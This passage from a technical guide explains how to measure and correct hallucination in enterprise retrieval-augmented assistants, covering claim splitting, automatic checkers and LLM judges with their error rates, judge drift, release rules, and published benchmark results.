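Each type needs its own definition of success. An abstention makes no claim about the contract, so a score based only on such claims leaves it out. Chen and colleagues had labellers record separately whether the article could answer the question and whether the assistant declined to answer. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) also tests conflicting sources separately. An answer has to identify the conflict to pass, and reporting insufficient information is not enough. Identifying the conflict is more useful to an employee, who could then ask which version is current.

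*EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026), a different project despite the similar name, has 500 questions about an invented technology company. For some questions, it lists statements that a correct answer must not contain, to catch systems that used a similar but wrong document. For the hosting question, such a list would include the 30-day notice period from the firm's backup contract.

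Of the 500 questions, 300 are fairly direct look-ups in a single document. Only 20 involve conflicting information and 20 have no answer in the collection, so an assistant could fail all 40 and still get 92% overall. Groups of 20 are also too small for precise results. If an assistant gets 16 of 20 right, its true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. With 80 right out of 100, the range narrows to 71% to 87%.

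A company should therefore report each type separately. Suppose an assistant handles 95% of ordinary questions correctly but only 40% of those with conflicting sources. Its overall score is about 93% if conflicts make up 4% of the test, and about 81% if they make up 25%. To estimate performance in daily use, the company can weight the types by how often they occur in its logs, though employees may not realise when a question has conflicting sources.

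Having knowledgeable employees answer the same questions also helps. Jiang and colleagues' human experts got 92% right on questions about a single part of a filing, 86% on changes over several years and 83% on comparisons between companies. If the staff who manage a contract cannot answer a question from its documents, the question may be ambiguous or its reference answer may be wrong. Someone should check both before counting the assistant's answer as an error.

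## Checking claims automatically and acting on the result

Two people with a good labelling guide can label a few hundred claims. An assistant that answers 500 daily questions makes several thousand claims a day, so a company needs an automatic checker for the rest. The checker also makes mistakes, and its score means little until the company has measured those mistakes.

### Splitting, matching, judging and adding up

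The check begins by splitting the answer into claims that someone could verify without seeing the rest of it. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) uses a language model for this. The model separates each sentence into single statements, replaces pronouns and incomplete names, restores missing relations of time, cause and comparison, adds context the claim depends on, and checks that the result is verifiable. For example, "It would cost €24,000" becomes "Leaving the hosting contract on 30 June would cost €24,000".

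A splitter that rewrites claims may also correct them. If the answer gave the notice period as 900 days, the splitter might write 90, and the checker would approve a claim the assistant never made. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) therefore instructs the splitter to copy claims exactly, even when they look implausible. Exact copying leaves pronouns unresolved, so a reasonable compromise is to let the splitter fill in names and dates from the answer but not change a number, a negation or a hedge such as "probably". *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) also tests each split claim for information absent from the original material.

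Splitters miss claims as well. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) compared the claims that an automatic splitter and a person extracted from research conclusions. About 95% of the splitter's claims matched the person's, but it found only 86% of the person's claims. Claims the splitter misses are never checked, so they don't count toward the score. *Decomposed Entailment* extracts at most ten claims from an answer, so any others also go unchecked.

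Next, the system chooses which passages to check each claim against. Using only the cited passages tests the citation, while using everything the search returned tests whether the claim has any support. If the assistant cited only the contract clause for the €24,000 fee, the claim would fail the first test because the annual charge is in the price schedule, but it would pass the second. Both results are worth recording.

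The checker then judges the claim. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) gives its judge instructions that are useful for derived claims. The judge labels each passage as supporting the whole claim, supporting part of it, contradicting it or irrelevant. If the claim depends on several passages, the judge must name at least two and explain why they are sufficient together. For the leaving fee, it would name the clause and the price schedule and show the calculation. For the predicted waiver, it would have only the friendly email, with no second passage connecting that email to the fee.

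Ordinary code can then reject a verdict that the judge has not justified. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a "supported" verdict stands only if the judge rated at least one passage as supporting the claim with a confidence of 0.6 or more and reported that the evidence covers the whole claim. Otherwise the code changes the verdict to "not enough information". If some passages support the claim and others contradict it, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence", which is correct for a contract that gives two notice periods without indicating which applies.

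Small differences in the judge's instructions change which claims pass. *RankJudge* (2026) has its judge accept "reasonable inferences" that combine several statements. Under this rule the judge would accept the €24,000 fee, but a lenient judge might also accept the predicted waiver. The instructions also exclude most claims that something is absent, so the judge would not check "The sources do not mention a waiver", even though that is one of the most useful sentences the assistant could write.

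Finally, the system adds up the verdicts. The share of unsupported claims gives long answers more weight than short ones, so a company should also count the answers that contain at least one unsupported claim.

### What each kind of checker misses

An entailment model classifies whether a passage implies a claim, contradicts it or does neither. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) describes how researchers use these three outcomes to judge faithfulness. Entailment models take little compute and work best when a passage states the claim in similar words. Many systems feed them one passage at a time, which fails for claims derived from several passages. For example, neither the contract clause nor the price schedule alone implies a fee of €24,000.

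Other checkers learn from labelled errors. The best-known collection of these is RAGTruth. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes it as 15,090 training answers and 2,700 test answers by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral and Llama-2. People marked every stretch of text that conflicted with the source or had no basis in it. The answers are split equally between replies to questions, summaries and descriptions of structured data.

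In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) trained Llama-2 models on this collection. The best model from five training runs caught 78.5% of the faulty test answers, and 80.8% of the answers it flagged were faulty. One run at each of the two model sizes produced nothing usable. A checker trained this way learns to spot the mistakes older models make on public text, which may differ from the mistakes a newer model makes on contracts.

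A general language model can judge claims without special training. It can follow a company's own labelling guide, combine passages and redo a calculation. Chen and colleagues found that a plain judge of this kind was competitive with specialised detectors, though all had ample room for improvement.

A general model can judge an answer from its own prior knowledge instead of the source. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge with the right source wrongly flagged 15% of correct answers. Given only the question and answer, it wrongly flagged 54% of them, apparently because it compared each answer with the one it would have given. If a software fault keeps the hosting contract from reaching the judge, the judge will still return verdicts, so the log should record the text it received.

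The fourth method tests how much a sentence depends on the passages. In *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, Bouke (2026) compares the probability of a whole sentence with and without the passages, as described earlier for single numbers. The score, called the gap, is the average difference in log probability per word.

A small gap is suspicious because it means the passages did little to make the sentence more likely. The method needs no labelled examples, and the scoring model can be different from the one that wrote the answer. But it has the same trouble with familiar values such as 90 days. It could also miss the predicted waiver, because an email about a supplier keen to keep its customer makes a sentence about a waiver more likely without supporting it.

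A simpler signal is the probability a model assigns to the sentence when the passages are present, but this works less well. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) explains that one reason is that a model can assign high probability to an answer it learned in training, whether or not the passages contain it. As the value-substitution tests showed, even correctly judging whether the passages support a claim does not reveal where the claim came from.

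### How accurate they are

Bouke compared the methods on the same sentences. The scores measure how well each checker ranks unsupported sentences as more suspicious than supported ones, on the same scale as before, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Checker | RAGTruth | Meeting summaries | Short factual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
| Context-dependence gap | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
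| AlignScore, trained to check consistency | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| MiniCheck, trained to check claims | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| General model with 14 billion parameters as judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

The judge performed best throughout but used about 28 times as much computation as MiniCheck. MiniCheck scored 0.831 on RAGTruth when given all the passages together and 0.792 when given them one at a time, so splitting up the evidence lowers the score even where most claims are not calculations.

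Good ranking does not show how many errors a checker will miss in use. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 2,675 RAGTruth answers. It compared OpenAI's gpt-6-sol with decision models, which return a fixed label and a probability instead of writing text. Three of the models had almost the same balanced accuracy, about 82.6%, but made very different mistakes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty answers caught and the share of sound answers passed. The last three columns apply these models' error rates to 1,000 hypothetical answers, 50 of them faulty.

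| Checker | Faulty answers missed | Sound answers flagged | Faulty answers caught | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 47 | 274 | 15% |
| jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | 40 | 137 | 22% |
| pplx | 31.5% | 3.2% | 34 | 30 | 53% |

A company that has people review every flag before release might choose gpt-6-sol, since it misses only three faulty answers. One that shows warnings directly to employees would do better with pplx, because half of pplx's warnings would be right. Some of the gpt-6-sol flags counted as false may be real errors that the human annotators overlooked. The whole test cost about $11 with gpt-6-sol and nine cents with pplx.

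Combining cheap checkers can also improve accuracy. When the strongest decision model passed its least confident cases to another decision model, balanced accuracy rose to 84.6%, at a small fraction of gpt-6-sol's cost. The stated confidence of gpt-6-sol is less useful for deciding which cases to pass on. Across all the error types tested, it was at least 90% confident in 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its errors.

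There is much less evidence on derived claims. The closest result from Liu and colleagues is on detecting contradictions within a document or a chain of reasoning, where gpt-6-sol reached a balanced accuracy of 77.1% and pplx 73.3%. On step-by-step reasoning, jev missed 81% of the contradictions. Detecting that two statements contradict each other is a different task from deciding whether €24,000 follows from two clauses, so these figures suggest only that checkers are less accurate when they have to reason.

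*Mycelium* (2026), a study of the field's methods, argues that a detector's score reflects both the method and the test used to measure it. A company should therefore make its own test. It could take 100 correct calculations from its documents, create 100 wrong versions by changing the result or leaving out a condition, and measure how many of each the checker flags. For simple sums, it is safer to have code redo the arithmetic and use the checker only to confirm the inputs.

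### Evidence sets with a guarantee

None of these checkers guarantees anything about its output. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) describes a method with a limited guarantee about the passages a reviewer sees. For each claim, the method returns one set of passages that may support it and another that may refute it.

The method needs a calibration sample, a set of claims for which people have marked the truly supporting and refuting passages. An entailment model gives each passage a probability p of supporting its claim, and the misfit is 1 − p. For every calibration claim that has support, the method records the misfit of the best supporting passage. It sorts these n numbers from lowest to highest and takes as its threshold the number in position

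k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the failure rate the company will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 claims and α = 0.10, the threshold is the 90th number. When a new claim arrives, every passage with a misfit no higher than the threshold goes into the support set. The refutation set has its own threshold, calculated in the same way.

The support set is guaranteed to contain at least one truly supporting passage with probability at least 1 − α. If the new claim resembles the 99 old ones, its best passage is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the first 90. The same holds for refuting passages. When a claim has evidence on both sides, the chance that both guarantees hold is at least 1 − 2α.

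This guarantee assumes that the calibration claims and the new claim are exchangeable, meaning they come from the same mix and their order carries no information. It also assumes that the search found at least one supporting passage. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average across claims, and it does not cover the final verdict or the truth of the documents.

In one example, the claim is that there were fewer than 40,626 confirmed coronavirus cases on a certain date. Two versions of the same Wikipedia paragraph give 40,625 and 40,627. The method puts one version in each set, so a reviewer sees the conflict. For the hosting contract, it could show the 90-day clause and the 60-day amendment side by side.

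With α = 0.10, the support set contained a true supporting passage for 92.1% of claims in VitaminC, a test collection built from such revisions. The sets averaged 3.3 passages, fewer than half of which actually supported the claim. On FEVER, another collection of Wikipedia claims, the support set contained a true supporting passage for 83.3% of claims, below the 90% target, even though Jenkins and Cardei had recalibrated the method on FEVER claims. They suspect that the claims varied too much between groups of pages for the two halves of the data to be exchangeable.

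The method abstains if both sets are empty. If only one set has passages, the method chooses that side. If both do, it compares their strongest passages and abstains when the difference is within a chosen margin. In the experiments that margin was zero, so in practice the method abstained only when both sets were empty.

This failed badly in a small live trial. A language model answered 60 questions, and its answers yielded 194 claims, mostly remarks about missing information. The retrieved passages contained no evidence for or against 142 of the claims, but the method did not abstain on any of these. The thresholds help to explain why. The support threshold, carried over from VitaminC, was a misfit of 0.918, so a passage needed a support probability of only about 8% to enter the set. Such a low requirement helps to catch every useful passage, but it also lets in irrelevant ones.

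The method also scores passages one at a time and does not model claims that depend on several passages together, such as the €24,000 fee. It is better suited to choosing passages for a reviewer than to deciding when an assistant should abstain.

### Judges that change their verdicts

A checker is hard to use for measurement if its verdicts change from one run to the next. Akarsu and Özdemir (2026) reported in *Universal Pathologies, Conditional Consequences* that GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 41% of 300 cases about aerospace requirements when they replaced the embedding model used for the search, although they described the judge and the output it read as the same.

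A fuller version of the work, *A Triple-Robustness Analysis of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Multi-Hop Requirements Traceability* (Akarsu, Büyükçolak and colleagues, 2026), corrects that description. The replacement had also changed the retrieved passages and the answers in 94% of cases. The judge was mostly given different material, so many of its changed verdicts may have been right.

The controls in the fuller version are more worrying. GPT-5.4 changed 12% of its verdicts when it judged identical inputs twice on the same day, and 44% when it judged them again eleven weeks later. GPT-4.1's later verdicts matched its earlier ones only about half the time, no better than chance, and the share of answers it accepted rose by 41 percentage points. The verdicts shifted even though Akarsu and colleagues list a single dated version of each model. A company comparing its scores from one quarter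 to the next could have reported a large improvement without changing its assistant.

Other judges have been much steadier on repeated runs. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 changed at most 0.24% of its verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 cases eight times each, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91% of them. Neither result covers drift over months, and a steady judge can still be consistently wrong. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes judges that returned a one-sided verdict on a claim even though, when asked separately, they quoted one passage for it and another against it.

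A company comparing two versions of an assistant should have the same judge assess both sets of answers on the same day. For close cases, it can run the judge several times with the passages in a different order each time and take the majority verdict, as *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* does with five votes.

### Correcting a score for checker error

A checker's raw score mixes the assistant's errors with its own. If people have labelled a sample, the company can separate them. Let π be the true share of unsupported claims, s the share of unsupported claims that the checker catches, and q the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags. The share it flags in all is

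f = πs + (1 − π)q

which rearranges to

π = (f − q) / (s − q)

Suppose the checker catches 80% of unsupported claims, wrongly flags 5% of supported ones, and flags 12% of all claims. The true rate of unsupported claims is then (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 9.3%.

Mulakkayala and colleagues give real figures for a more error-prone checker, a general model with 32 billion parameters. It flagged 2,584 of 6,921 claims (37.3%), although people had marked only 1,206 (17.4%). It caught 85.8% of the marked claims and wrongly flagged 27.1% of the others. Putting these figures into the formula gives 17.4%, the same share that people marked. The match is exact only because the error rates were measured on the same claims. On new claims, those rates would be estimates.

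The result is sensitive to those estimates. Even with 400 labelled supported claims, if the measured false-flag rate is 5%, the actual rate could plausibly be from 3% to 7%. In the first example, that would put the true rate of unsupported claims between 6.8% and 11.7%. If the formula gives a negative number, the estimated false-flag rate is too high for the new claims or the sample was too small.

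A checker's overall false-flag rate also depends on the mix of claims. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of stated claims but 30% of derived ones. If employees start asking for more calculations and the share of derived claims rises from 10% to 30%, the overall rate rises from 4.8% to 10.4%. The assistant would look worse without having made any more errors. The correction should therefore use separate error rates for stated and derived claims.

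A company can avoid relying on old error rates by having people label random samples of both flagged and unflagged claims. If 12% of claims are flagged, and people find that 62% of the flagged sample and 2.1% of the unflagged sample are unsupported, the estimated overall rate is 0.12 × 62% + 0.88 × 2.1%, which is again about 9.3%. Labelling only flagged claims would miss the unsupported claims that weren't flagged.

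Flags become less reliable as the assistant improves. If 2% of its claims are unsupported, 1,000 claims include 20 unsupported ones, of which the checker catches 16. It also flags 49 of the 980 supported claims, so only 16 of its 65 flags, about a quarter, are correct. The corrected score may still be useful for tracking quality, but deleting every flagged claim would remove about three supported claims for each unsupported one.

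### Deleting, replacing or rewriting a flagged claim

Mulakkayala and colleagues tested what happens when a system acts on the flags automatically. They took 916 answers that their trained detector had flagged, split them into 7,926 claims and had the 32-billion-parameter checker judge each one. Claims with a support probability below 50% went to repair. The system deleted them, replaced them with the closest text from the source, or had a model rewrite them. If a replacement or rewrite failed a further check, the system fell back on a simpler repair. One of three judges, Llama-3.1-70B, gave these results:

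| Repair | Claims kept | Answers the judge still considered faulty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.4% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Replace with source text | 71.6% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 70.5% |

Deletion reduced the faults most but removed more than a third of the claims. All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, but the share of answers they marked as faulty varied widely. One of them, Gemma-2-27B, marked more than 94% as faulty whatever the repair.

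Rewriting worked well when part of a claim was right. A news summary reported that a woman was arrested on 26 March and could face 15 years in prison, but the source supported only the possible prison term. Rewriting the claim kept the 15 years and removed the date, while deleting it removed both. Replacement sometimes produced nonsense. In one restaurant description, the system replaced a claim about the ambiance with a complaint about the menu.

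The repairs also changed 83.5% of the 176 answers in which annotators had marked no error. Some of those edits may have removed faults the annotators missed, but the checker's high false-flag rate means others probably did needless damage. Nobody measured whether readers found the repaired answers more useful.

In the hosting answer, the assistant can delete the invented claim of a waiver in 2023. It would do better to replace the predicted waiver with what the email contains and note that the email does not mention the fee. It should not delete the €24,000 fee merely because no passage contains the figure. If code can reproduce the fee from the clause and the price schedule, the figure should stay. Otherwise, the assistant can show the inputs and leave the total to a person.

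### From claims to answers

Employees act on whole answers, where small error rates per claim add up. If 2% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, as in the earlier calculation for eight-claim answers, about 18% of ten-claim answers will contain at least one error. False flags add up in the same way, so a checker that wrongly flags 5% of supported claims would flag something in about 40% of ten-claim answers that contain no error.

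However, claims in the same answer are not independent. If the search misses the price schedule and the model invents an annual charge, the monthly charge and the leaving fee will be wrong too. An outdated clause can make both the notice period and the deadline wrong. Errors therefore cluster in fewer answers. If 2% of claims are wrong, the share of ten-claim answers with an error could be as low as 2%, if every claim in each faulty answer were wrong, or as high as 20%, if each faulty answer had only one error. Counting faulty answers directly is better than calculating their number from the claim rate.

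Clustering also makes a sample less informative than it looks. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) warns that its own statistical tests overstate their precision because they treat claims from the same answer as independent. A standard adjustment divides the number of claims by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of claims per answer and ρ measures how alike the verdicts within an answer are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten claims per answer and ρ = 0.2, 3,000 claims from 300 answers are worth only about 1,070 independent ones. Answers can cluster as well. If all 300 depend on the same three contracts, they reveal little about the rest of the collection.

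A sample with no failures does not prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 answers, that chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so the true rate could still be as high as about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. The upper limit is approximately 3/n with no failures and 4.7/n with one.

### A release rule

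A company can turn these limits into a rule for deciding whether an assistant is ready. The percentages below are only examples, and each company has to set its own according to how serious a mistake would be. An answer fails if it contains at least one unsupported claim of the type in question.

| Type of claim | Highest acceptable share of failed answers | Sample needed with no failures | Sample needed with one failure |
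|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, legal terms and obligations | 0.5% | 600 | 950 |
| Other facts about the company | 2% | 150 | 240 |
| General background with little potential for harm | 5% | 60 | 95 |

Every answer in a sample has to contain a claim of that type, and the answers should draw on many different documents. The company should fix the sample size beforehand, because adding answers until the result looks good biases the result. People have to label the claims for the strictest row, because a checker with a 5% false-flag rate would produce about 30 false flags in 600 supported claims and could miss the few real errors. At three minutes per answer, labelling 600 answers takes 30 hours, which is a modest amount of work for an assistant that will quote prices to customers.

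If a wrong answer about the leaving fee cost the firm €24,000, even a 0.5% chance of error would cost it €120 on average each time someone relied on an unchecked answer, so the assistant should still show the clause and the price schedule beside the fee. For this type of claim, it should also show a figure only if the figure matches a current passage or code has reproduced it from current passages.

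The rule also needs a minimum for completeness, or a repair system could pass by deleting more of each answer, as Mulakkayala and colleagues warn. A company might require the assistant to give all the necessary points for at least 90% of answerable questions, and fail any version that drops below that, even if its support score improves.

### What to log and resample after launch

Tracing the checker's errors requires more data than the retrieval log described earlier, which is enough for tracing the assistant's errors. For each claim, the system should store the wording after splitting, the passages the checker received, the checker's verdict and confidence, the versions of its model and instructions, and what the system then did with the claim. It should also keep the answer as it was before any repair, because without it nobody can find out whether a deleted claim was right.

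A fixed set of about 300 labelled claims can show when the judge drifts. Before launch, the company has the judge assess them several times to measure how often its verdicts normally change. It then repeats the test every week. If 12% normally change, as with GPT-5.4, chance alone would produce weekly figures of roughly 8% to 16%. If a figure falls well outside that range, or the share of claims the judge accepts rises steadily, people should label a new sample and recalculate s and q before anyone relies on the score.

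Every month, people should also label a random sample of new answers, drawn from both flagged and unflagged ones, with extra samples for prices, legal terms and obligations. User complaints are useful for finding faults but not for estimating how common they are, since users report only what they notice. The company should take a fresh sample whenever it changes the model, the instructions, the search or how it splits documents, and when a large batch of new contracts arrives. If the failure rate for a type of claim exceeds its limit, the assistant can go back to quoting the relevant clauses for those questions until a new version passes the release test.

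## What published tests show on business documents

A company that is still choosing an assistant has no answers from it to label, so it usually starts with published scores. The best-known tests cover language models rather than finished assistants. They give the model the right document and check whether the document supports its response, so they don't test search. Newer tests also make the system find the evidence, and some of their results are much worse.

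### When the model already has the document

Vectara, which sells software for building RAG systems, has published a leaderboard of models' hallucination rates since 2023. In late 2025 it replaced the test's 1,000 articles with 7,731 new ones, some as long as 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words). They cover ten subjects, including law, medicine and finance, and about half are difficult. The easy articles include a personal essay about panic attacks, and the difficult ones include a passage from a reference manual on how a chip's pins control how it starts up.

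The model has to summarise each article in at most a fifth of its length, using only the information in the article, and the prompt forbids inference. HHEM, Vectara's checker, then scores each summary from 0 to 1. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. It excludes articles that a model declines to summarise, but Vectara separately reports how often each model answered.

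At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. Google's far more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Vectara's breakdowns show higher rates for complex articles and, in general, for longer ones. Rates on the old articles had been much lower, but Vectara made the new test harder because the leading models' scores had bunched together. The increase therefore doesn't show that the models got worse, and scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

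Summary length may explain part of the gap between models, because each summary gets a single verdict. If 0.5% of each model's claims are unsupported and errors are independent, a model that puts seven claims in each summary will fail on 3.4% of its summaries, and one that puts in 29 will fail on 13.5%. That is almost exactly the gap between Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Pro. Vectara also measures the average length of each model's summaries, so a buyer can check whether length is a plausible explanation.

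A second test of this type comes from Google. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes four tests of factual accuracy, one of which measures support, which the paper calls grounding. Each prompt in the grounding test contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request to answer a question, summarise or rewrite. The model must use only that document. The documents come from finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. A response fails if even one claim that needs support lacks it.

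A response also fails if it is evasive, even if the document supports it. For example, the user asks why revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model writes only that the company "faced challenges".

Google DeepMind (2025) launched the four tests in December 2025 with Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for machine-learning competitions. Kaggle runs the evaluations and keeps some of the prompts private. These are some of the launch scores:

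| Model | Grounding | Questions from memory | Questions with web search | Average of all four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 63.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% | 62.4% | 49.4% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% | 74.8% | 52.0% |

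The fourth test, which has no column here, uses questions about images. The average is a poor guide for choosing an enterprise assistant. o3 averages slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.5 despite a grounding score 26 points lower, because it answered many more questions correctly from memory, which doesn't help with a private contract. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led the grounding test with 76.17%, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko.

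The grounding test leaves out much of what makes an assistant useful. Cheng and colleagues told the people who wrote the prompts to avoid mathematical or logical reasoning, expert knowledge and questions about what an author intended. The test could include a question about the hosting contract's notice period, but not one about the cost of leaving on 30 June or whether the account manager's email hints at a waiver. A high score is good evidence that a model can report what a document contains. The test doesn't measure derived claims, and it catches overdrawn claims only when a model makes them unprompted. Both this test and Vectara's always supply the document, so neither shows what a model does when the search has missed the price schedule.

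### How much the judges distort the scores

The usual objection to Vectara's leaderboard is that the company scores it with its own checker, HHEM. Vectara sells HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinations, and it recommends both at the end of its announcement of the new leaderboard. High hallucination rates are good for that business, so Vectara has a reason to make the problem look large, though no obvious reason to favour one model over another.

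A more serious problem is that the announcement gives no error rate for HHEM on the new articles. If HHEM catches 80% of faulty summaries and wrongly flags 3% of sound ones, the correction formula given earlier lowers Flash-Lite's rate from 3.3% to about 0.4%, while Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6% hardly changes. The ranking itself could be wrong if HHEM wrongly flags sound summaries more often in one model's writing style than in another's.

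In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Vectara researchers Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) say they built FaithJudge because current detection methods are limited. FaithJudge is a language-model judge that sees examples of hallucinations that people have marked. The researchers use it for a second leaderboard, which covers question answering and descriptions of structured data as well as summaries. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports hallucination rates of 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 11.9% for GPT-4.1 and 16.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These figures aren't comparable with HHEM's, because both the judge and the tasks are different. "Vectara's hallucination rate" can therefore mean a figure from the old HHEM test, the new one or FaithJudge.

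The FACTS grounding test averages the scores of two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, because models tend to favour their own output. Cheng and colleagues compared both judges' ratings with human ratings of 320 responses. The counts below are calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall they published.

| Judge | Ungrounded responses caught | Grounded responses wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|
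| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 (49%) | 42 of 252 (17%) |
| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 (68%) | 69 of 252 (27%) |

With these error rates, a model whose responses were all grounded would pass 83% of the time with one judge and 73% with the other, for an average score of 78%. GPT-5.2 scored 76%, only two points lower, so a buyer who concludes that one in four of its responses contains an unsupported claim could be badly mistaken.

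The calculation is rough because the judges' error rates seem to vary from model to model. By the same arithmetic, a model that never produced a grounded response would still score 42%, yet o4-mini scored 29%. Some of that gap may come from responses that failed for being evasive. The published margins of error, about two points for most models, account only for the choice of prompts, not the judges' mistakes. The test can distinguish o3 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but small differences between the top-scoring models mean little.

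### Finding the evidence in long documents

*XL-DocBench* (2026) tests whether a system can both find the evidence and read it. It has 1,519 questions about annual reports, regulations, clinical guidelines, technical manuals and other long documents. The questions come with a median of 211 pages and a maximum of 2,303. Nearly three-quarters of the questions need evidence from more than one page, and 218 have no answer in the documents.

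Models drafted the questions, and 194 human experts checked the answers and marked the supporting pages. The researchers removed questions that a model could answer without the documents. They also removed the easier questions, which partly explains the low scores. Each question has a fixed rule for grading the final answer, which avoids the problems with judges. But the main score covers only the answer, so a system can get full marks without citing the right page.

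The table shows results for some of the systems. The last column is an estimate from the other two. "Text" and "images" mean that the model received the whole document in that form. SimpleDoc and MDocAgent instead search the document and pass selected pages to the model.

| System | All questions | Questions without an answer | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, images | 22.9% | 88.3% | about 12% |
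| GPT-5.2, text | 30.9% | 83.6% | about 22% |
| GPT-5.4, text | 37.3% | 70.6% | about 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, text | 39.8% | 66.8% | about 35% |
| GPT-5.4 with SimpleDoc | 44.0% | 60.7% | about 41% |
| GPT-5.4 with MDocAgent | 35.0% | 22.0% | about 37% |

A system that always abstained would score 100% in the third column and 0% in the fourth, so GPT-5.2's high score in the third column is not enough to show that it is careful. GPT-5.2 also had less text to work from. The researchers limited the text to 80% of what each model can take in, which is about 205,000 tokens for GPT-5.2, while the average document has 227,000. Some of its abstentions may have been right only because the rest of the document was missing from its input.

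The last row matters most for anyone buying an assistant. Adding MDocAgent to GPT-5.4 raised its score on questions with an answer by about five points but cut its score on questions without one from 71% to 22%. *XL-DocBench* attributes the drop to partly relevant pages making the model more likely to answer, which agrees with what Joren and colleagues suspected about retrieval and confidence. SimpleDoc, with the same model, raised the first score more and lowered the second far less. A score for GPT-5.4 alone would not have predicted either result, so a company has to test the whole product.

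The best scores were higher for calculation than for ranking items or checking sets. The best system got 55% on questions that change a condition and ask for the new result, and 51% on questions that combine several values. The best scores were only 36% for ranking items, 36% for finding what one set contains and another lacks, and 31% for checking that a set is complete. A firm could therefore expect more trouble with "Which of our supplier contracts have no leaving fee?" than with "What would leaving cost if the annual charge rose by 5%?" If the assistant misses one contract, its list is wrong even though every entry has support.

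### Supported claims about the wrong company

Gibba, Mandara and Mohamed are developing Konexium, a research tool that attaches a source to every fact it reports about African companies. Their paper *Attribute or Abstain* (2026) compares it with two much simpler systems that use the same language model. One ranks stored web pages by keywords and passes the best five passages to the model. The other runs a web search and passes on the top five pages. In November 2026, all three answered 150 questions in English, French or Portuguese.

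Some questions asked for companies of a certain type, such as cold-storage firms in Kenya. Another 66 asked for details like the website and head-office city of a named company. Gibba and colleagues invented 24 of those names, and for those the only right response was to give no details. A judge, gpt-6.1-sol, compared each claim with the page it cited. A claim failed if the page did not support it or it was about a different company from the one in the question.

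| System | Claims supported (average per question) | Available details given with support | Blanks that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 98% | 63% | 73% |
| Web search | 98% | 78% | 85% |
| Konexium | 68% | 0% | 52% |

The last two columns cover only the questions about named companies. "Available details" are those that appear on a public page. If a detail doesn't appear on any public page, the correct answer is a blank.

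Konexium gave no supported details about any company it was asked about. It started no research on 45 of the 66 names, and it reported different companies for 20 of the other 21. When asked about the fictitious Benue Crestline Agro Industries Ltd, it returned 17 firms. The product had checks for assessing each company it found, but none for whether that company matched the name in the question. The two simple systems gave no details about invented companies.

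Many of Konexium's wrong answers would pass an ordinary support check, since the cited page describes the company in the claim. The same would happen if the firm asked about its hosting contract and the assistant answered from the backup contract. "The backup contract requires 30 days' notice" would have full support but wouldn't answer the question. A checker therefore needs the question as well as the claim and the passage.

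Konexium left 89% of the unanswerable details blank, but mostly because it had not acted on the request at all. When it did research the question, it left 55% of the unanswerable details blank. A company testing abstention should check that an assistant that leaves a detail blank has searched for it.

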